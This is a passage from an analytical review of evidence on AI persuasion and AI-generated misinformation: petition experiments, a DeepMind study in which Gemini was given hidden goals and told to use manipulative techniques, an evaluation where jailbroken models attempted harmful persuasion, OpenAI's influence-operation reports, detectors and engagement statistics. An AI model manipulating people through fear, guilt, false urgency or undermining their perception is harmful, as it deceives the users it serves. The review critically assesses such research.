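The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered about the political issues, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who were given a second chance to donate after about four and a half months showed no remaining effect from either AI or human persuasion. A small lasting effect could still matter if people talk to persuasive chatbots often, but none of these experiments tested repeated conversations on the same issue. The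 fading matters little for fraud, because the victim only has to believe the story until they send the money.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

Most of these experiments measure opinions, but most of the harm people worry about requires action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part twice. Each participant talked to an AI about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons, child poverty or pig welfare. The researchers told the AI to win a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed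 to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, the conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. This is a share of people, unlike a change in points on an opinion scale. The average donation to the organisation rose by 8p, and participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with it when offered the chance to switch to another charity. In the second experiment, with 9,950 responses and some newer models, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

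The researchers then tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also won the most signatures, as they would if opinion tests were a good guide to action. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

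Fifteen and eight are very few data points for a correlation. By the standard formula, the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with one from about −0.60 to 0.79. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points. With roughly 1,000 people per strategy, the measured effects of eight equally good strategies would typically spread over about four points by chance alone, and that noise hides any real relationship. The correlations are therefore not evidence of a link between the two effects, but they don't rule out a moderate or even a strong one.

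Comparing the prompts gives better evidence of a gap between changing opinions and changing actions, because it does not depend on a correlation. In the first experiment, prompts to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, but both produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, the information prompt changed opinions the most of the eight strategies and produced the fewest signatures. The strategy that produced the most signatures let the model choose freely among all the techniques, including getting people to plan exactly when they would act and leading them from small commitments to bigger ones.

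The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already cares about child poverty can't be persuaded much further, but may never have got round to signing anything.

A test that records only opinions can show that a model has some influence, since both opinions and signatures went up on average, but it may be a poor way to decide which of two models is more dangerous. A developer that used opinion change to choose the most worrying of the eight strategies would have picked the one that won the fewest signatures. An opinion-only test would also miss people who already half-believe something and need only a push to act, such as an investor already keen on cryptocurrency when a fraudster makes contact.

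Signing a petition is a very small commitment, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and people may need more convincing before they risk their savings. If so, opinions could matter more for bigger decisions than they did here.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues' study for Google DeepMind, which compared conversations to one-sided information cards, also measured both beliefs and actions. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. DeepMind used some of the results to assess the model for release. Each participant dealt with one of three domains. In public policy, they considered a policy under debate in their country. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between a fast-acting supplement with more side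 effects and a gentler, slower one. The researchers invented the funds and supplements.

A third of participants read the cards. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

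Participants then believed they could commit small amounts of real bonus money to their choice. They could donate to a group campaigning on the policy, stake up to $1 on their investment plan, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table gives results calculated from the published counts. The rows on changed preferences include only people who initially opposed the option that the cards or the model promoted.

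| Outcome | Cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On finance and policy, the model changed many more minds than the cards did, but it had a much smaller effect on how much money participants bet. Finance was the only topic where the difference in bets was too large to attribute to chance. Even there, the bet is an ambiguous sign of influence, because participants bet on the plan they ended up with, whether or not it was the one the model promoted.

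Akbulut and colleagues report their results mainly as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than the underlying percentages do. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund or were undecided, the odds of moving much further towards it were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards. In percentages, 49% moved that far with the AI and 17% with the cards, so the AI made this about three times as likely.

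The comparison with cards also affects which domain looks most dangerous. The researchers conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the manipulative AI strengthened existing preferences in 59% of such people in health, compared with 49% in finance. Health looks safer because the cards there did almost as well as the AI, at 58%. The health cards contained reviews from supposed focus groups, which the researchers suggest may have been more convincing than the analysts' arguments on the finance cards. A developer could therefore make a model look safer by giving the control group more persuasive cards.

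Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every outcome. For example, they were more willing to commit money on health and policy, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. The researchers take this as a sign that results on AI manipulation from one region may not hold in another. That may be right, but these comparisons combined people who talked to the AI with people who only read cards, so the differences don't show that the AI affected Indian participants differently.

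### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The same study measures both efficacy (how successful a model's attempts at influence are) and propensity (how often the model uses manipulative techniques). To measure propensity, the researchers had a second AI model check the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The second model found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when the first model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

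The model instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the model without those instructions, but had little or no extra success. As the table shows, 49% of opposed participants changed sides in one group and 46% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and donations were the same. This may be because even the model instructed to manipulate used none of the techniques in about 70% of its responses, so both groups may have read mostly ordinary arguments.

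The finding may not extend to the other domains, where the researchers did not count techniques. In health, the model instructed to manipulate clearly changed more minds, 55% against 41%. The counts are also uncertain, because the AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of harder cases.

Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

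Propensity is much cheaper to measure because it does not need human participants. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal et al., 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures only propensity. Models talked to simulated people about topics that included conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts, and another model judged whether they tried to persuade. Many leading models often did, and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety training) could make them more willing. The test shows whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion, but not whether anyone would be convinced.

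Using simulated people may also distort measurements of how often a model tries to manipulate. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the share of responses with manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model had instructions to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it did not.

Tests need to measure both how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how often those attempts succeed (efficacy). Suppose one model tries to manipulate in 50% of its conversations and succeeds in 2% of those, while another tries in 5% and succeeds in 20%. Both manipulate the user in 1% of conversations, but the first model would look ten times worse than the second if only propensity were measured, and ten times better if only efficacy were.

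### Paid listeners and one-sided conversations

Participants in all these experiments were paid for their attention. The typical political conversation in the comparison with experts lasted 14 minutes, and Rand notes that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it.

The stakes were also low or invented. The supplements in the DeepMind study were fictional, so participants had no existing preferences among them. Akbulut and colleagues note that their study left out situations where influence could be stronger, such as companionship, romance, and highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people.

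Participants' knowledge of the experiment can also affect the results. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they may have been more on their guard than people who suspect nothing. The researchers also explained the experiment to them afterwards. DeepMind's participants had to watch a video and pass a quiz on what had really happened. Such explanations are ethically required, but they mean that Lin and colleagues measured the effects a month later in people who had already learned what the chatbot was doing. Real deceivers don't explain what they did, so the false beliefs they create might last longer.

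Finally, participants in these experiments heard no opposing arguments. DeepMind's researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they could not look up the invented charities. Outside the lab, someone who receives a suspicious investment offer can search for the company's name or ask a relative. Voters in an election also hear from the other candidate, whose campaign can use the same chatbots. If two opposing chatbots each move opinions by 10 points on their own, together they could leave the average voter's opinion roughly unchanged.

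## Platform and company records of what circulates

Participants in laboratory tests are always shown the test item, so applying the results to ordinary life also requires knowing how much AI-generated media people encounter there. Researchers can rarely measure this directly, so they mostly use records kept for other purposes, such as fact-checks, moderation reports and lists of banned accounts.

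### One platform, four percentages

Suppose that in one week, a platform's users publish 1,000,000 posts and spend 5,000,000 minutes viewing them. AI made or altered 100,000 of the posts. Most of these are adverts, jokes and art, but 500 are fakes that present invented events as real. Few people see the fakes, which get 500 minutes of viewing in total. Fact-checkers flag 1,000 posts as false, including 80 of the AI fakes.

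| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of posts involves AI? | 100,000 / 1,000,000 | 10% |
| What share of flagged falsehoods is AI-generated? | 80 / 1,000 | 8% |
| What share of posts is a deceptive AI fake? | 500 / 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| What share of viewing time goes to deceptive AI fakes? | 500 / 5,000,000 | 0.01% |

All four answers are correct, and the largest is a thousand times the smallest. One can also change without the others. If the fact-checkers hire more staff and flag another 1,000 written rumours, the 8% falls to 4% although the number of fakes has not changed. If one fake goes viral and takes 50,000 minutes of viewing from other posts, the share of viewing time rises about a hundredfold, to 1%, while the share of posts stays the same.

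Viewing time is the closest of these measures to exposure, and it determines how often someone scrolling through a feed sees a fake. It is also the hardest for outsiders to calculate, because platforms hold the viewing data.

Even platforms often publish figures that don't measure how much AI content users saw. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation on its services during that year's major elections. Like the 8% in the example, this is a share of flagged falsehoods, so it depends on which posts the fact-checkers managed to check.

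### Fakes that somebody noticed

Fact-checkers' archives allow comparisons over several years. *AMMeBa*, a dataset that Google researchers and their collaborators released in 2024, classified images from published fact-checks up to November 2023. AI-generated images became common only late in that period, well after the press had begun to worry about them. Simpler methods, such as giving a genuine picture a false caption, still accounted for most cases. But fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, seem important and can be checked, so their archives partly reflect their priorities.

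Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts, draws on a much larger group of people. A user who thinks a post is misleading writes a note explaining why, and other users rate the note. As Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, X shows the note to everyone only if people with different perspectives agree that it is helpful, so a simple majority is not enough.

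X's published algorithm finds this agreement by fitting a model to all the ratings:

rating ≈ μ + a + b + (v × w)

Here μ is the average rating, a is how generously this user tends to rate, and v is the user's viewpoint. The note's slant is w, and b is its helpfulness after the algorithm accounts for slant. If users on one side like a note and users on the other dislike it, the algorithm attributes their ratings to slant, so b stays low. In the standard version, X displays the note only if b reaches about 0.4.

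A fake gets a visible note only if enough people see it, someone suspects it and finds evidence, and raters who usually disagree accept that evidence. Notes therefore over-represent fakes that are popular, easy to check and not very convincing. But these raters may agree more easily that a picture is AI-generated than that a claim about taxes is misleading. This would make AI fakes look more common relative to other falsehoods, so the overall direction of the error is unclear.

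*The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024), an early study based on Community Notes, covered December 2022 to September 2023. AI-generated media increased over the period, with a first spike in March 2023 after the release of version 5 of the image generator Midjourney. Most of it was neither political nor malicious. Among 82,076 posts with visible notes between January 2023 and January 2025, Drolsbach and colleagues classified 7.3% as AI-generated. X users had already identified these posts as misleading, so the figure gives little indication of the share among all posts.

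*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) extended the record to January 2026, after the arrival of realistic video generators such as Veo 3 and Sora 2. By then users had written 2,316,374 notes, including 1,806,168 that called a post misleading. Keyword searches for images matched 112,629 notes, and those for video matched 133,682. The resulting dataset has more than 150,000 posts, but it includes miscaptioned and conventionally edited pictures, so its size is not a count of AI fakes.

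The same study found that AI-generated items became harder to detect over time. If note writers also find them harder to detect, they will miss a growing share of fakes, and the number of fakes with notes could stay flat while the true number rises.

Changes in who writes the notes can distort the trend too. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that X began allowing AI to write notes in September 2025, which could increase the number of fakes that receive notes even if the number of fakes stays the same. It also describes a note that wrongly disputed genuine footage of an American protest. A screenshot of the note spread before users had finished rating it, and led to public accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated the video.

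### Private messages and new accounts

WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so researchers who want to study them have to ask users for copies. *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (Garimella, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) draws on tens of thousands of messages from hundreds of private groups in one Indian village, collected with participants' consent. The researchers classified by hand 604 items marked "forwarded many times", a label the app adds automatically to messages that people have passed on repeatedly.

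In *How prevalent is AI misinformation*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) used an Indian collection of roughly two million messages. They found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages, or about 1%. They excluded text and audio messages and may have missed some AI images. The result also predates realistic video generators.

The 1% for WhatsApp is a share of viral messages, whether true or false, while the 7.3% for X is a share of posts flagged as misleading, so these figures don't show that AI content was seven times rarer on WhatsApp.

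Donated messages are better evidence of exposure than fact-checks, because each message at least reached someone's phone. However, the donors are volunteers, and people in the groups with the most extreme or embarrassing content may be the least willing to share it.

Another method is to open a new account and record what the platform recommends. Kapwing, a video-editing company, did this on YouTube in 2025 and classified 104 of the first 500 short videos, or 21%, as AI "slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content. Kapwing also examined 15,000 of the most popular channels and found that 278, just under 2%, published only slop. The first figure is a share of recommended videos and the second is a share of channels, so the tenfold gap is another example of the denominator problem. Neither figure estimates how often YouTube viewers see deceptive fakes, because slop need not deceive anyone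 and the 21% comes from a single account with no viewing history.

### Detectors and labels

A detector could in principle check a random sample of posts, including those that nobody reported. But when fakes are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them, as a human viewer's do, so researchers have to correct the flagged share. With H and F now standing for the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate:

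true share of fakes = (flagged share − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Suppose a detector flags 5% of a sample, catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 4% of real items. The estimated share of fakes is (5% − 4%) / (90% − 4%), or about 1.2%. If the detector instead wrongly flags 3% of real items, the estimate nearly doubles to 2.3%, and if it wrongly flags 5%, the estimate is zero. Researchers therefore need a precise false-alarm rate for the kind of media in the sample.

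Detector accuracy is usually known only for benchmark datasets, and detectors do much worse elsewhere. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that had circulated on social media or that people had submitted to a detection service. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which would bring a detector that started near 1 close to guessing. Commercial detectors and those retrained on the new material did better, but worse than human forensic analysts.

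Ho and colleagues explain why detectors' performance falls. Detectors look for traces such as flicker between frames, unusual frequency patterns, or blinking and pulse signals that a synthetic face fails to reproduce. Newer generators leave fewer of these traces, and platforms erase others when they compress a video. A clip recorded from a screen and uploaded again may have lost most of them.

General-purpose chatbots are not a reliable way to identify AI-generated media. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, between February and August 2026. Researchers used AI tools to make fake election images, video and audio, then asked chatbots whether the items were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated.

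Counting posts with an "AI-generated" label avoids the need for a detector, but platforms label only what uploaders declare or their own systems recognise. Those systems often rely on information that the AI tool stores in the file, and Ho and colleagues point out that re-encoding the file or taking a screenshot can remove it. To find out how much labels miss, an auditor can upload items known to be AI-generated. The publication Indicator did this with 516 posts on several large platforms in 2025, and only about 30% received a label. That rate probably doesn't apply generally, since an auditor's uploads may differ from those of ordinary users. If it did, the true number of AI posts would be more than three times the labelled number.

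California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to provide information on the origin of images they generate, and free public tools for detecting synthetic media. When the Brennan Center repeated its recognition test after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed. Google's Gemini had put a visible watermark on its images in the spring, but the researchers found in another follow-up test in October 2026 that it no longer did.

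### Influence operations that AI developers catch

Unlike platforms, AI developers can see what people ask their models to produce. OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations since 2024. They describe how operators work, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such operations are, because they include only operators who used OpenAI's models and got caught. Developers have no record of what people produce with freely downloadable models on their own computers.

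A developer may see only part of the work behind an operation, even when it catches the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. For example, an operation that OpenAI reported in August 2026 used ChatGPT to write comments promoting the "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, many of which were copies of real academic work.

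OpenAI compares operations using the Breakout Scale, which sorts them into six categories by how far they have spread. Ben Nimmo published *The Breakout Scale* in 2020 at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", a cluster of accounts on X |
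| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Iranian social media comments, October 2026 |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute, August 2026 |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles under false names, October 2026 |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
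| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None so far |

None of the first five operations OpenAI reported, in May 2024, scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Nimmo's explanation at the time was that operators struggled more with distributing content than with producing it (Michigan Public, 2024). The later cases support this explanation. The Burke Institute operation posted on five platforms but reached only the low end of Category 3, and most of its posts had few views, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

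The clearest evidence of deception in these records comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (8 October 2026). Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. One, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer, but his Instagram account was based in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

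An editor who publishes such an article has normally believed a false identity and acted on that belief. Unlike most other sources in this section, the published article therefore records deception during someone's ordinary work, with no researcher watching or paying them to take part.

The operators may have deceived editors fewer than 100 times, because the total includes syndicated articles, which outlets republish from one another. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, and an editor who has accepted a writer once may not check again. Some editors may also have liked the articles enough not to care who wrote them. To calculate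 a success rate, researchers would need the number of pitches that editors ignored or rejected.

The false belief was also about the author, and may not have extended to the content. Publication does not show how many people read the articles or changed their minds. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but followers don't necessarily read the articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate social media comments, which got few views, likes or replies.

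Accounts differ on how much AI added. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write authentic-sounding articles, which he thinks they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. OpenAI thinks both October operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. They can both be right, since forgers have long invented journalists but have not always written fluent English. A skilled human editor could also have polished the articles, though perhaps at a higher price.

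The Russian operation scored higher on the scale, but it is weaker evidence of deception by AI-generated media. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru, posing as the education authority in Lima and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 because of this response, the first time it had rated an operation so highly.

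The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The event apparently happened, so the Polish politician may have been wrong only about who was behind it. Grading the operation also takes judgment. If a school really held an event because of a forged instruction, that is arguably a concrete action, which would put the operation in Category 6.

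The Breakout Scale measures how far a message travels, which is easier to observe than its influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can measure influence only as a change from what people would have done without the message. By that standard, a high category on the scale gives researchers reason to look for harm but does not show how much occurred.

An operation in a low category can still do harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that some operations do not need a large audience. It cites one that the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a business used Anthropic's model Claude to run fake personas that promoted political narratives for clients. Anthropic said that operations that work by building relationships and joining communities need a different measure. An operation could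 stay in Category 1 and still do a good deal of damage if a fake persona won the trust of twenty officials.

### What data researchers can get

Anyone can download the full record of Community Notes, which is one reason so many studies use it. Data on the posts themselves is harder to get. Drolsbach and colleagues got likes, reposts and view counts through X's research interface, but its restrictions meant they could estimate the author's political leaning for only 27,985 of their 82,076 posts. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts, and it now offers approved researchers its Content Library instead.

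The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can request public data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that only the platform holds, if they need it to study certain serious risks to society in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

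The second route could allow researchers to request a random sample of views, which would avoid both the selection by fact-checkers and the wrong denominator. The sample would have to be very large. Suppose one view in 10,000 is of a deceptive AI fake, as on the invented platform when every view lasts equally long. A sample of 10,000 views would then contain only one on average. A million views would contain about 100, enough to estimate the share to within about 20% of its true value, provided that someone could classify all million correctly. Researchers would still need people to share their chats in order to study encrypted messages.

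## Why shares and comments do not show who was deceived

Platforms count views, likes, shares and comments automatically, so these engagement figures are often the first numbers available about a fake. They do not show how many people it deceived. People also share fakes that they find funny or want to expose, so treating each share as a person fooled overstates deception. The counts also miss some of the deception, because most people who see a fake never react to it, and many of them may believe it.

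### Sharing without believing

*Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) reports an experiment in which some participants explained why they would share news headlines they thought were false. The most common reason, given in 22% of explanations, was that the story was entertaining or that it would be fun to see which friends fell for it. Other explanations were that participants were curious whether people would believe the story (17%), wanted to point out that it was false (11%), or hoped someone would check it (10%).

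Participants were willing to share only 4% or 5% of the headlines they thought were false, but even at that rate, people who are not deceived by a fake can account for most of its shares if few people believe it. Suppose that 1,000 people see a fake and only 100 believe it. If 20% of the believers and 5% of the others share it, 20 believers and 45 others do so. More than two-thirds of the shares then come from people who were not deceived, even though a believer is four times as likely to share.

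Political loyalty is another motive. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024) cites research on Twitter which found that people knowingly spread false news that favours their own party when they have reason to show which side they are on. They shared less of it when accuracy became more important to them. Participants in *Folk Models of Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) guessed that some people enjoy the trouble a false post causes. *An ontological analysis of misinformation in online social networks* (2021) points out that others share a falsehood to discuss or correct it, and that most studies assume sharers don't know the content is false.

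People may also like or share AI-generated media because they admire the craft. Everything on the video app Sora is AI-made, so a like there more likely signals admiration than deception. Still, *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes some commenters who wrote that they had briefly forgotten this and thought a video was real. Others suspected that the rest of the commenters were bots.

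Activity from automated and paid accounts does not show what anyone believes. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One page belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until someone took it over, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI images. It gained 328,900 followers in a week, and its second post under the new name got more than 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments. DiResta and Goldstein consider this kind of growth suspicious, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the likes came from real people.

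### Jokes that lose their label

Satire can make researchers overcount or undercount the people deceived, because many people share it as a joke and some take it literally. *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) notes that satirical sites usually keep their disclaimers small, so their stories spread as real news. *Fake or Real?* (2020), a study of Arabic satire, reports that officials and well-known news outlets have passed on satirical stories as fact. It adds that readers can easily miss the signs of satire once someone reposts a story without its source. Pictures have the same problem, and *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020) gives examples of satirists altering photographs to illustrate their stories.

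Readers may also lack the local knowledge needed to recognise a joke. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked language models to explain satirical news. The models identified the satirical devices more accurately in an American publication than in an Australian one. Human readers may have similar trouble with satire from other countries. All this evidence shows that people sometimes take satire literally, but it does not measure how often.

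*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes an AI-generated recording from Sudan that lost its label. Members of the public made it in March 2024. In it, Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, appeared to conspire with civilian politicians before the country's civil war. Its makers said it was AI-generated, but other people later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it. A count of its shares would combine people who knew it was AI-generated with people who had no way of knowing.

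*Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* reports that platforms have flagged genuine satire as false, so a dataset of flagged posts may include jokes that most readers understood.

### Believing without reacting

In 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of a kitchen became one of the most viewed posts on Facebook. DiResta and Goldstein report that it had 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions, or about one interaction for every 21 views. The share of viewers who reacted may have been lower, since one person can both like and comment on a post.

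Few views on X lead to a like or repost. The 82,076 misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had more than 168 billion views, 823 million likes and 115 million reposts. That is about one like for every 200 views and one repost for every 1,500. If 1% of those views left someone with a false belief, the false beliefs would outnumber the reposts by about 15 to 1. This shows how much deception could occur without affecting the share count, but it isn't an estimate of people deceived, because one person can account for several views.

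People may also act on a false belief in ways the platform does not record. Some of the Facebook pages offered products that did not exist, and apparently fake profiles approached commenters about buying them. A payment to one of these sellers would be a much better sign of deception than a like, but it would not appear in the engagement figures.

### The study of 82,076 misleading posts

Drolsbach and colleagues compared engagement with AI-generated posts to engagement with other misleading posts. They used Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to check whether the Community Notes on each post referred to AI-generated content. They counted a post as AI-generated if at least one of its visible notes did, which gave 6,024 posts (7.33%). They then used the same model to rate each post's believability as low, medium or high, based on its text and its images or video stills.

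It gave a low rating to 76.83% of the AI-generated posts and 61.50% of the others. Medium ratings went to 16.87% and 32.64%, and about 6% of each group got a high rating. But the AI-generated posts still got more engagement:

| Measure | AI-generated posts' lead, simple averages | Lead after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40.19% | 12.28% |
| Likes | 47.82% | 19.25% |
| Reposts | 16.90% | 15.91% |

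The last column comes from a regression, which estimates the difference between posts that are otherwise alike. The controls included the month, topic, tone, type of media, size and age of the account, and ratings for believability and harmfulness. The regression predicts the logarithm of each count, so a coefficient of b means that AI-generated posts got e^b times as many reactions. For reposts, b was 0.148, so AI-generated posts got about e^0.148 = 1.16 times as many. The controls account for most of the lead in views but hardly any of the lead in reposts.

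Across the whole dataset, posts with medium or high believability got fewer likes and views than posts with low believability. In a version of the regression with one extra control, medium believability was associated with about 22% fewer likes and 16% fewer views.

People may share AI fakes because they are fun. Entertainment was the subject of 19% of the AI-generated posts and 10% of the others, and posts that the model classified as satire got more reposts and likes than those in the catch-all category. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sharing reflects persuasive properties of AI-generated content. Amusement seems to fit the low believability ratings better, but the data cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody asked readers what they believed.

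The model's believability ratings are open to doubt. The researchers told the model that users had identified every post as misleading, which someone scrolling through a feed would not know. This may be why it gave most posts of both kinds a low rating. As a check, three people looked at 100 pairs of posts, each with one post the model had rated high and one it had rated low, and chose the more believable. They agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but this was the lowest agreement for any characteristic tested. The check left out posts with a medium rating.

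Human readers' judgments give some support to the model's ratings. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), participants rated AI-written fake news as about 20% less accurate than fake news written by people. However, that experiment tested news text, while most of the AI-generated posts on X had images or video.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found that believable posts spread further. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, studied 13,732 misleading tweets from 2021 and early 2022, when Community Notes was a pilot project called Birdwatch. Note writers marked 94.2% of the tweets as easily believable, and after controls, these tweets got 217% more retweets than the rest.

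Part of the reversal may come from changes in the platform and its users, and part from the choice of raters. Someone who writes a correction has probably decided that other people might fall for the post. Seven outsiders rated 150 of the tweets on a five-point scale. The tweets that the note writers had called believable averaged 3.61 and the others averaged 3.25, which is not a large gap. The relationship between believability and sharing seems to depend a good deal on who judges believability, and neither study measured what the people sharing the posts believed.

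The dataset also limits what the newer study can show about how far AI-generated posts spread. It contains only posts with a visible note, and a post usually needs an audience before anyone corrects it, so whether a post is included depends partly on how far it spread. If an AI-generated picture needed twice as many viewers as a written rumour before someone proved it false, the AI posts with notes would tend to have more views than the rumours with notes, even if AI posts in general spread no further than rumours.

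### Reading belief from comments

Comments seem more informative than shares because people put their reactions into words. To turn comments into data, researchers collect a sample, try to remove those posted by automated accounts, and define categories such as "believes", "doubts" and "unclear". The researchers or a language model then assign each comment to a category, which is called coding.

Comments are most useful for judging who was deceived when commenters say whether they think an item is real or AI-generated. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* used a language model to sort comments from a Reddit forum by whether they judged an item to be AI, real, both, something else or unknown. Most of the comments contained a verdict, because the forum exists to judge whether media is AI-generated and the researchers had filtered out many comments without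 reasoning. Most comments elsewhere are less explicit. DiResta and Goldstein saw Facebook users congratulate an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting, and concluded that many did not realise the images were fake. But most of the comments they saw did not address whether the images were artificial.

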